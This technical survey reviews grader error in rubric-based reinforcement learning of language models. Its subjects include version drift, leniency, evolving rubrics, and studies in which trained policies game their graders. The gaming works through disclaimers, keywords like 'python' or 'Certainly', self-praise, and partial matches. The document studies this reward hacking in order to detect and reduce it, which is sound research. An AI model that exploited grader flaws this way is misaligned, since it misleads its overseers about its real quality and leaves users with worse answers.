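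If the grader gives each response an overall score, GRPO cancels a shift that is the same for every response, but a change in how the grader ranks responses changes which ones training encourages. Growing leniency is a bigger problem when the grader judges each criterion as met or not met, because it changes only the verdicts near the boundary. This alters the false positive and false negative rates instead of raising every score by the same amount.

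To test whether more information would narrow the gap between versions, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same factual notes about each proposal. The notes narrowed the gap by at most 0.14 standard deviations, and irrelevant notes in the same format had similar effects, so the versions were responding differently to the same evidence.

Sunkavalli found that scores on student essays shifted in all five version changes tested, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that switched versions between grading two equally good classes could have reported a 133-point decline. Calibrating each version against essays scored by people reduced this false decline to 0.1 points but did not remove the graders' disagreements about particular essays. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five cases, so these updates affected more than the overall level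 of scores.

Developers cannot always keep using the same version of a hosted model. The provider closed access to Claude Sonnet 4 midway through Sunkavalli's study, which had to continue without it. Developers who run an open model on their own machines can keep the same weights for as long as they like.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of models as peer reviewers, found that differences between model versions persisted under three changes to the prompt and the client software. It recommends reporting the model version and checking any score threshold against current human decisions each time the version changes.

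### When a fixed grader meets stronger writers

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a grader's true negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejects, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the answers came from stronger models. This result, which Gupta and Joshi cite, should worry anyone who relies on a fixed grader, though the study compared different models and did not train any.

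The study used 15 models as both writers and graders. Each wrote 64 solutions to every problem, including 2,347 mathematics problems from eight benchmarks. The researchers then sampled eight solutions per problem from each writer, half of them correct where possible. Every grader judged these solutions without seeing the right answer. To compare writers fairly, the researchers calculated the true negative rate only on problems that every writer got wrong at least once.

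When grading mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. Youden's J can't be larger than the true negative rate, so the grader's J for Qwen3-32B's solutions was at most 0.17, even if it accepted every correct one.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes made by the models that write the solutions. A weak model often contradicts itself, which is easy to notice, while a strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer. A separate model that checked the solutions for obvious errors found fewer in those written by stronger models.

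The two writer models behind the headline figures differ in family as well as strength. Qwen3-32B, unlike Llama, belongs to the same model family as the grader, so its reasoning may have more closely resembled the grader's own. This can't be the whole explanation, because the true negative rate fell for nearly all graders in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning.

A low true negative rate does not necessarily mean that more wrong answers get rewarded. Suppose the weaker writer is wrong half the time, the stronger one is wrong 10% of the time, and the grader accepts all correct answers. About 24% of the accepted answers from the weaker writer would be wrong, compared with 8% from the stronger one, because the stronger writer makes fewer mistakes. But the grader's verdicts would do little to identify which of the stronger writer's answers were wrong, and a policy needs that information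 to keep improving.

Error rates also depend on how hard the prompts are. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that graders rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Graders often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so they rejected correct work when their own answers were wrong. A developer who moves to harder prompts as the policy improves could therefore see more false negatives, even if the grader and the policy's writing style stayed the same.

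It is unclear how far this applies to rubrics. For a criterion such as "names a side effect of ibuprofen", the grader has to find something in the text, and a more fluent response shouldn't make that much harder. Criteria about whether an argument or diagnosis is correct are closer to the mathematics task and seem more at risk.

Gupta and Joshi call the result a hypothesis for graders with reference answers, because the main evidence comes from graders without them and from settings outside reinforcement learning. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, the gap between the frozen training grader and Claude 4 Sonnet widened, which fits the pattern, but the gap would look much the same if the policy had learned to exploit the grader.

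### Rubrics revised during training

Some methods change the criteria on purpose while the policy learns, because a fixed rubric may miss later faults that its author didn't foresee. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility scores the same as one that doesn't.

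Their method adds criteria at every training step:

1. The current policy and a comparison model each answer the prompt. The comparison model is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step.
2. A second model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of answers and lists meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns these into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new ones.
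4. The grader scores the policy's answers on the human-written and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The next step begins with the human-written rubric and an empty list of additions, so the same prompt can have different criteria each time it comes up.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on general and expert prompts. The first two columns of results show scores on held-out prompts with fixed, human-written rubrics. The last two show the win rate of the model trained on general prompts on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses, before and after correcting for length.

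| Training rubric | General rubrics | Expert rubrics | AlpacaEval | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written only | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, previous policy | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

Adding criteria from pairs improved all four results over human-written rubrics alone. The length correction reduced the AlpacaEval gain from 8.6 points to 2.4, so longer answers probably account for much of the original gain.

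The answers in the single-answer row came from the reference model, which does not change as the policy learns, yet criteria drawn from them did nearly as well on the held-out rubrics. Much of the benefit there may come from having more criteria based on real answers, and less from updating the criteria to follow the policy. The gap on AlpacaEval is larger.

The researchers also prove that leaving out criteria distorts the policy update by at most an amount proportional to the missing criteria's total weight. This supports adding criteria only if they belong in the ideal rubric and have the right weights. The proof also assumes that the grader applies the criteria correctly.

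In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a different procedure to train a research agent that searches the web and writes cited reports. Before training, GPT-4.1 uses search results to write permanent criteria for most prompts. At each training step, it reads all the agent's reports on a prompt and proposes additional criteria. Some reward useful findings that the rubric had missed, and others penalize bad habits such as copying sources word for word to improve citation scores.

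GPT-4.1-mini then grades the reports. The software drops any added criterion on which every report scores the same, and keeps only the remaining ones whose scores have the highest standard deviations. Without the evolving criteria, the average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap grew as training continued.

Ranking by standard deviation could favor criteria that the grader can't apply consistently. For a met-or-not criterion, the standard deviation is highest when half the responses pass, which is also what happens if the grader decides by coin toss. The filter by Chen and colleagues, which removes criteria on which graders disagree, would be a natural first step. Shan and Shao warn more generally that updating the rubric and the policy together risks feedback loops and criterion drift.

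#### Why the scores stop being comparable

Changing the rubric doesn't disrupt GRPO within a step, because all the responses in a group are graded on the same criteria. But it makes scores from different steps hard to compare. Suppose an early policy advises the worried parent to take the baby to a doctor and avoids suggesting medicine first. A later policy also asks about warning signs, but by then the rubric includes a new 4-point criterion for putting the urgent advice first, which neither policy meets.

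| | Original rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Early policy | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Later policy | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The training log would show a rise from only 0.70 to 0.71, even though the policy improved a great deal on either rubric alone. Dropping criteria once every response meets them hides progress in the same way.

Shao and colleagues report that higher training reward in the *DR Tulu* run did not always mean better benchmark results. The reward fell when their search service ran out of credit and jumped after a restart, but neither change indicated much about the policy's quality. Yet the model was significantly better at step 1,900 than at step 1,000, just before one of the search failures.

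Keeping a separate evaluation fixed solves much of this problem. Rezaei and colleagues did so by leaving the new criteria out of their held-out rubrics. Another option is to regrade saved responses from earlier steps with the final rubric, as content analysts recode old texts after changing a rule.

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) refine a set of general instructions for writing criteria, then keep those instructions fixed during training while a model writes new criteria for each pair of responses. The scores still can't be used to track progress, because each response's reward depends on a comparison with another response from the same group.

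### Telling a better policy from a more lenient grader

Suppose a grader passes 50% of the policy's responses on the criterion "sends the user to a doctor" in week 1 and 66% in week 6. The policy may have improved, or the grader may have become more lenient. A fixed check set can distinguish between these explanations if the policy's new responses are about as hard to grade as the old ones.

The developer saves 200 responses with labels from clinicians, 100 that meet the criterion and 100 that don't, and keeps them out of training. The grader judges this set in both weeks. Rearranging the formula for a grader's expected verdict gives an estimate of how often the policy truly meets the criterion:

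share truly met = (pass rate − false positive rate) ÷ J

The table shows week 1 and three possible results for week 6.

| | Unmet items passed | Met items failed | J | Policy's pass rate | Share truly met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 50% | 50% |
| Week 6, same grader behavior | 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 66% | 70% |
| Week 6, more lenient grader | 38 | 6 | 0.56 | 66% | 50% |
| Week 6, some of each | 24 | 6 | 0.70 | 66% | 60% |

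If the grader's results on the check set are unchanged, the policy has improved by 20 points, more than the 16-point rise in its pass rate. If the grader now passes 38 of the unmet items, its leniency explains the whole rise. These are estimates, and with 200 check items the 50% figure in the lenient case has a margin of error of about 9 points.

A smaller set can still be enough to detect a change, because both versions grade the same items. In Sunkavalli's test, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, while detecting the smallest change would have taken about 100. Met-or-not verdicts carry less information than essay scores, so they will usually require more items. It also helps to run the old grader twice to see how many verdicts change by chance.

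The check items should resemble the responses the grader normally sees. The new Gemma version looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on Zhang and Yang's specially chosen set, but only 0.11 stricter on ordinary proposals. Zhang and Yang suggest using about 200 grading calls to diagnose an update before relying on it. Their results for Mistral are a good reason to repeat the test for each kind of task.

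A fixed check set, like any test set collected before training, contains only old responses. Suppose the grader is unchanged, but the policy now writes vague advice that sounds like a referral. Among responses that don't meet the criterion, the grader might pass 38% of the new ones but still only 10% of the old ones. The developer would see the second row of the table and conclude that 70% of responses met the criterion, when the true figure could still be 50%.

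To catch this, clinicians need to periodically label a fresh sample of the current policy's responses. Their standards may have changed since week 1, so the developer can mix some of the original check items into the new batch without marking them. If the clinicians now label those items differently, the developer should settle what the criterion means and relabel the check set before concluding that the grader has become less accurate or that the policy has improved.

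## Grading errors that the trained model learns to exploit

If new labels from clinicians show that an unchanged grader now makes more mistakes, the policy's training may be the cause. A grading error is exploitable when the grader gives undeserved credit for a feature that the policy can learn to produce, such as a format or a stock phrase. Responses with the feature get higher rewards, so training makes the feature more common, and the grader's error rate rises.

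### How one mistake becomes a common one

Suppose a grader applies the ibuprofen criterion "sends the user to a doctor" but often mistakes a general disclaimer for advice to see a doctor. Among responses that don't meet the criterion, it passes 80% of those with a disclaimer and 5% of the rest, so its error rate depends on how often the policy writes disclaimers. The last column assumes a false negative rate of 10%.

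| Unmet responses with a disclaimer | False positive rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.8% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 42.5% | 0.48 |
| 95% | 76.3% | 0.14 |

A developer who tests the grader before training sees only the first row, but GRPO can then push the policy toward the last row. Suppose none of eight responses to a prompt tells the user to see a doctor, as the criterion requires, and the grader wrongly passes only the one with a disclaimer. On this criterion alone, that response gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Training then makes all of that response's text more likely, including the disclaimer. A random false positive would get the same advantage, but random errors would occur on different kinds of responses, so no feature would become more likely on average.

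Once nearly every response has a disclaimer, the grader passes most responses whether or not they mention a doctor. The criterion then does little to train the policy to recommend seeing a doctor.

When a criterion has a negative weight, the dangerous error is a false negative, because the policy can learn to commit the fault in a form the grader doesn't detect.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

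In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this on sums of decimal numbers, where software can check every answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO and added one kind of error at a time to the checker. The table shows how often each trained model solved new problems on a single attempt.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
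|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

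Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%. The false negatives linked to the formatting mark did almost no harm, because the policies learned to leave the mark out. False positives linked to a feature did much more harm. When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50, so nearly every response earned the full reward and learning stalled.

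The two keyword rules differ only in the keyword. Under the "Certainly" rule, the policy put the word in front of mostly correct working. Under the "python" rule, it wrote imitation code followed by an invented result, so training rewarded a method that almost never gave the right answer.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated a "conditional advantage" for three-word phrases in the starting model's responses. This is the average advantage, using correct rewards, of the responses containing a phrase. It is positive if those responses tend to be right more often than other responses to the same problem. The researchers then trained about 60 policies, each with a checker that passed any response containing one particular phrase. The table gives the final share of correct answers in four of these runs.

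| Phrase's starting frequency | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6% of responses | 72% | 89% |
| 12–13% of responses | 68% | 2% |

Phrases that usually appeared in correct answers led to a plateau, even if they were fairly rare, because the policy learned them together with the correct work. Among phrases that usually appeared in poor answers, those the policy already used often led to collapse, while rarer ones usually faded before the policy could exploit them.

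The size of the undeserved reward also matters, but the phrase experiment did not vary it. When the "python" rule applied only 80% of the time, training slowed but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policies no longer exploited the rule. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that is too low, but that advantage is calculated from the true rewards and doesn't depend on how often the error occurs.

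The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the damage. In one test, accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer, instead of both, halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted but made the results worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. The damage also depended on the starting policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

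Some features are hard to exploit because the policy can't produce them reliably. When the checker passed any response within a certain length range, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, and learning was only delayed.

False negatives can also change a model's behavior. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then kept getting better at arithmetic. By the researchers' measure, the error only caused a delay, but it would also leave English-speaking users with answers in Chinese.

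### Which error the policy finds first

Those errors were simple rules that the researchers wrote themselves. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used real model graders that compare mathematics answers with a reference. Such graders sometimes accept responses with no useful content at all. For 14 kinds of these responses, the researchers measured how often the starting policy wrote them and how often the grader passed them. They call the product "exposure":

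exposure = responses per training step × share showing the pattern × share of those that the grader passes

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and passes 60% of the time would earn about three undeserved rewards per step.

Policies exploited the grader in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern they exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only six. Exposure therefore predicted the first exploit, but in a few runs the policy later shifted to a different pattern that the grader accepted more often.

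The trained model exploited grading errors only on hard prompts, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. When most responses in a group fail, a response that passes by mistake gets a large advantage, such as the +2.65 in the disclaimer example. If the grader had passed six of the eight responses, each would have received an advantage of only +0.58.

Lyu and colleagues had to add these patterns to the starting policy by fine-tuning it on examples. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained any of them, and policies without the added examples exploited nothing in 300 steps. That is reassuring for such crude patterns but less so for rubrics, because general disclaimers are already common in ordinary writing and wouldn't have to be added. Exploits can also look normal. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), another study of mathematics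 graders, the exploits that policies found were ordinary wrong solutions.

### The same training with a weak and a strong grader

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for exploitation of real rubric graders. They trained Qwen2.5-7B four times, once for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and grader (GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B), and kept the rest of the training setup the same. They compared the graders' verdicts with those of a reference panel of three models, which never affected training. On the starting model's responses, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of verdicts in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science.

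Every 25 training iterations, the training grader and the panel graded the policy's responses to the same 300 test prompts. A higher score from the training grader can reflect real improvement, exploitation or both. The researchers therefore focused on criteria that the grader now marked as met but had marked as not met at the previous checkpoint:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·U ÷ Σ w·N

Here w is the criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new, and U is 1 if all three panel models mark the criterion as not met. If the new credits are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the whole panel rejects only the 5-point one, the rate is 50%.

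| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed almost the same rise on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, so policies of this size also exploit a weak grader.

The formula is conservative because it counts a credit as legitimate if even one panel model accepts it, so the researchers describe their figures as lower bounds. The figures are guaranteed to be lower bounds only if the panel's unanimous rejections are always right. In a separate test against medical and science experts, the unanimous signal had a macro F1 of about 80, so some of the rejected criteria were probably met.

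The rate also includes random errors, so it can rise when real learning slows. Suppose all criteria have equal weight and a grader newly passes 100 of them, 40 by random mistake. Later, when the policy has less left to learn, the grader newly passes 60, again 40 by random mistake. The rate rises from 40% to 67% without any exploitation.

The scores are better evidence. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising, but the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Random errors with constant rates couldn't produce this divergence, because the expected reward would rise only if the policy truly met more criteria. The policy's score on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, followed a similar pattern, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and falling to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.316 at step 450.

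*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures exploitation as a growing gap between the training grader's score and a stronger grader's. It notes that a fixed bias in either grader can't create this gap's growth, because it only shifts that grader's curve by a constant. But a bias tied to a feature of the responses, such as length, could. If the stronger grader were unfairly harsh on long answers, the gap would widen as answers got longer, even if the training grader made no errors. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the average response became about four times as long.

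#### Why the published error figures don't give J

Mahmoud and colleagues report false positives and false negatives as shares of all verdicts, so their figures can't be used directly in the formula for Youden's J. If 30% of the science criteria were truly met, which is close to the panel's score for the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini had a false positive rate of about 28%, a false negative rate of about 15%, and a J of about 0.57. Random errors at that level would slow learning but wouldn't reverse it. Gupta and Joshi repeat the published shares in their survey as though they were error rates, so the figures there have the same problem.

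### Three kinds of mistaken credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit and the whole panel refused it. They sorted them into three types:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion has several requirements, and the grader passes a response that meets only some of them. The original ibuprofen criterion, which asked for both side effects and advice to see a doctor, invites this mistake.
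- **Implied content treated as stated (34.6%).** The grader fills in a claim or a reason that the response never gives.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The response covers the right topic or a related idea, but doesn't make the specific point that the criterion requires.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. The researchers conclude that the weaknesses are basic to rubric grading. Their method may exaggerate the similarity, because they told GPT-5.4 to describe the cause of each mistake in one sentence, mentioning only its logical structure and not the topic. Another model then sorted the sentences.

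The grading prompt already told the graders to pass a criterion only if every part of it was met, so repeating that instruction seems unlikely to help much. Splitting compound criteria before training would remove the opportunity to pass a criterion when only some of its parts are met.

### A signal for when to stop

Running three panel models at every checkpoint is expensive. As a cheaper warning sign, Mahmoud and colleagues compare the policy with a version of itself that can read the rubric. At each checkpoint, they add the rubric to the policy's instructions and generate ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the same policy makes those responses with the rubric and without it:

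gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

If these averages are −1.3 and −1.0, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap came closest to zero partway through training, then leveled off or widened again. With GPT-OSS-120B, it kept shrinking until the last checkpoint. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training grader's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so with GPT-4o-mini it gave no sign that training should stop.

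The practical gain was small in the runs where the researchers calculated it. Across the three policy sizes trained on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, versus 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward. The gap also can't detect a bad rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, it kept improving even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers.

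### Known biases in a rubric grader

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by planting one bias at a time. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two copies of Qwen3.5-27B. One scores the response against the rubric, and the other only checks whether a chosen feature is present:

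training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × feature

The feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if not. Because the rubric score and the bonus are separate, the researchers can see when the policy starts to gain from the bonus instead of better work. They date the onset to the first step where the reward has clearly diverged from the rubric score and the feature is common among top-scoring responses. They try 12 combinations of thresholds and report the most frequent result.

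They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, with four features on each. The table's odds ratio compares how common a feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in the unsuccessful ones. The final column gives HealthBench scores for training on HealthBench, and scores on IFBench, an instruction-following test, for training on VerInstruct. Training without a bonus gave 47.4 on HealthBench and 33.3 on IFBench.

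| Training data | Rewarded feature | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Fixed format | none | – | – |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
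| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Warm tone | none | – | – |

Within each dataset, policies exploited a feature earlier if it correlated with good responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such features along with the good responses. Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most damage on both tests. This resembles the arithmetic result, where features that correlated with poor work caused collapse if the policy exploited them.

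The explanation has less support than the researchers claim. They say it also holds for bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but they tested only one feature per dataset at those sizes. In both cases, the policy exploited the feature with the lower odds ratio first. A larger bonus did make exploitation start earlier. For particular words on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

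Once exploitation began, it usually spread fast. The fixed format on VerInstruct was the exception, probably because the policy had trouble producing it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the format in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features.

In two of the eight settings, the policy never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues think the rewarded features were too rare for the policy to discover in time, since few medical answers follow a rigid format and few instruction-following tasks call for a blessing at the end. This fits the results of Lyu and colleagues, but nobody extended the two runs to see whether exploitation would eventually appear. Chance may also matter, so a single run without exploitation is weak evidence that a grader is safe. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten training runs with a yes-or-no grader collapsed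 and the other five did not, although only the random seed differed.

### Would a stronger grader solve the problem?

The comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues is a good reason to pay for a better grader. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the exploitation rate didn't rise, and the training reward stayed close to the panel's score. The better grader also reduced the harm from a poor rubric. Overall quality on medical prompts, judged without the rubric, fell by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.26 points under GPT-4o-mini. In the study that Gupta and Joshi cite on harm from less accurate graders, graders with at least 92% accuracy improved the policy.

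Higher accuracy on a fixed test doesn't always make a grader harder to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a small grader with a version trained further to check answers. The specialized version was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard prompts and exploited the original in only one. The extra training had raised its false positive rate on some worthless patterns, which were too rare in the test data to noticeably lower its overall accuracy.

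A stronger grader can also make exploitation harder to see, because a reference panel can't flag mistakes that it shares with the training grader. In another experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, policies exploited graders that didn't reason step by step, at every size tested. Policies trained with reasoning graders learned to write answers that the separate reference grader also scored too highly, and won 89.6% of creative writing comparisons on a chat benchmark.

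The panel's rejection of 15% to 28% of new credits under GPT-OSS-120B is similarly uncertain. Against medical experts, that grader had a macro F1 of 80.2, while the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. In science, it scored 80.1 and they scored between 79.4 and 81.3. Since the panel was hardly more accurate than the grader, many of those rejections could be the panel's errors. Finding out would require expert labels on the disputed credits.

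A much stronger grader is easy to find when the policy is small, but a company training one of the most capable models may have no such grader. Zhou and colleagues also found that graders catch fewer mistakes by stronger writers.

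## Ways to reduce the effect of grader error

Developers who can't get a stronger grader can still change how they use the one they have. Which change helps depends on the error. Wang and colleagues treat a grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Repeated votes and statistical corrections address random error in the grades. Bias depends on features of the response, such as its length, and recurs whenever the same grader reads that response. To reduce bias, developers can add a different grader, make the reward less predictable or give the grader less to decide. None of these methods supplies a requirement missing from the rubric, so developers have to add it, either during training or, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes, before training starts.

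### Combining two graders

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. They changed only the grader, which gave each response one overall score. Before training, the model scored 0.257 on the English part of HealthBench.

| Training grader | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 |
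| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |

Averaging the marks from Gemini and DeepSeek produced a policy that scored 0.307, between the scores of the policies trained with each grader alone. Averaging reduces the effect of each grader's bias, but half of it still reaches the policy.

Liu and colleagues therefore made two changes. The first gives more weight to the grader that is surer of its rating. Before a model outputs a rating from 1 to 5, it assigns a probability p(k) to each possible rating k. The method turns these probabilities into an expected rating E, a variance V and a confidence c, and then combines the two graders:

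E = Σ k × p(k)

V = Σ (k − E)² × p(k)

c = 1 ÷ (1 + V)

reward = (c₁E₁ + c₂E₂) ÷ [5 × (c₁ + c₂)]

Suppose grader A assigns 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a 5, while grader B is split evenly between 2 and 4. A's expected rating is 4.1 with a confidence of 0.92, and B's is 3.0 with a confidence of 0.50. If the graders are weighted by confidence, A gets 65% of the weight and the reward is 0.74, compared with 0.71 for a plain average.

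The second change removes responses on which the graders strongly disagree:

disagreement = |E₁ − E₂| ÷ 4

If this exceeds a threshold (0.30 in the medical runs), the software replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group. The response's advantage is then zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. In the invented group below, response 2 is the one just described, and the graders are equally confident about the others.

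| Response | Grader A | Grader B | Disagreement | Reward | Reward minus mean, all kept | Reward minus mean, disputed one dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 0.10 | 0.92 | +0.20 | +0.23 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 0.28 | 0.74 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.33 | −0.29 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 0.35 | 0.84 | +0.12 | 0 |

Without the rule, training would encourage response 4 more than response 2, mostly because grader A liked it.

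| Graders | Method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average, disputed responses dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Average, disputed responses dropped | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weights | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weights, disputed responses dropped | 0.364 |

The full method beat the best single grader by 2.5 points. Liu and colleagues credit most of the improvement to dropping disputed responses. The third row is hard to reconcile with that explanation, because dropping disputed responses with plain averaging produced a worse policy than either DeepSeek or GPT-4o-mini did alone.

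Chance may explain part of this, because the confidence intervals on HealthBench account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. Two results suggest that this variation is large. With whole-number ratings, thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 drop the same responses under the published formula, yet the two policies scored 0.301 and 0.330 on a subset of HealthBench. In another test, the researchers replaced the confidence formula with the probability of the grader's most likely rating. In the example above, that would change grader A's weight only from 65% to 64%, but the policy's score fell from 0.336 to 0.214. On GPQA-Diamond, where the researchers did train five policies per method, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single grader scored 0.406, which is not a significant difference.

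The HealthBench scores have another weakness, because GPT-4o-mini scored the test and was also a training grader. Liu and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash, from another model family, rescore the saved answers. The full method still came first with 0.355, ahead of the policy trained with DeepSeek alone at 0.332. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini alone fell from 0.339 to 0.308. The one trained with Gemini and DeepSeek with dropping fell from 0.347 to 0.322 and no longer beat DeepSeek alone.

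Grading 6,400 responses with this method cost $4.46, compared with $18.42 for GPT-4o as a single grader. The policy trained with GPT-4o as the grader scored 0.335. Reward computation took about twice as long as with GPT-4o-mini alone because the software called the two graders one after the other.

#### What disagreement can and can't reveal

In four further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the rule dropped about a quarter of the responses. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases, so its leniency caused nearly all the disputes. In one case, the rubric required a clear statement that doctors should not override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the response argued that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Dropping the response prevents an undeserved reward but also the penalty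 that DeepSeek's correct rating would have caused.

When both graders make the same error, they don't disagree, so the rule can't catch it. This is a serious limitation, since Kohli found that graders share many errors, and Mahmoud and colleagues found the same types of mistake in a weak and a strong grader.

Adding graders can lower accuracy. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) combined Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama-3.1-8B by majority vote on 80 chatbot conversations. The panel matched 57.1% of the reference labels, while Gemini alone matched 60.4%. Llama matched only 19.4%, so the result is evidence against including weak graders more than against panels in general.

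*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight graders on 1,248 human-reviewed decisions about citations. No single grader reliably matched the human decision on disputed cases. To make the reward less noisy, the study suggests choosing graders that agree closely or combining ones that don't. It also suggests having people settle the disputed cases. Choosing graders for their agreement is risky, however, because they can share the same biases.

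### Why GPT-OSS-120B looks both strong and weak

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as their strong grader, and the medical policy trained with it reached 0.316 on HealthBench. In one table in *Judging the Judges*, the policy trained with the same grader scores 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266.

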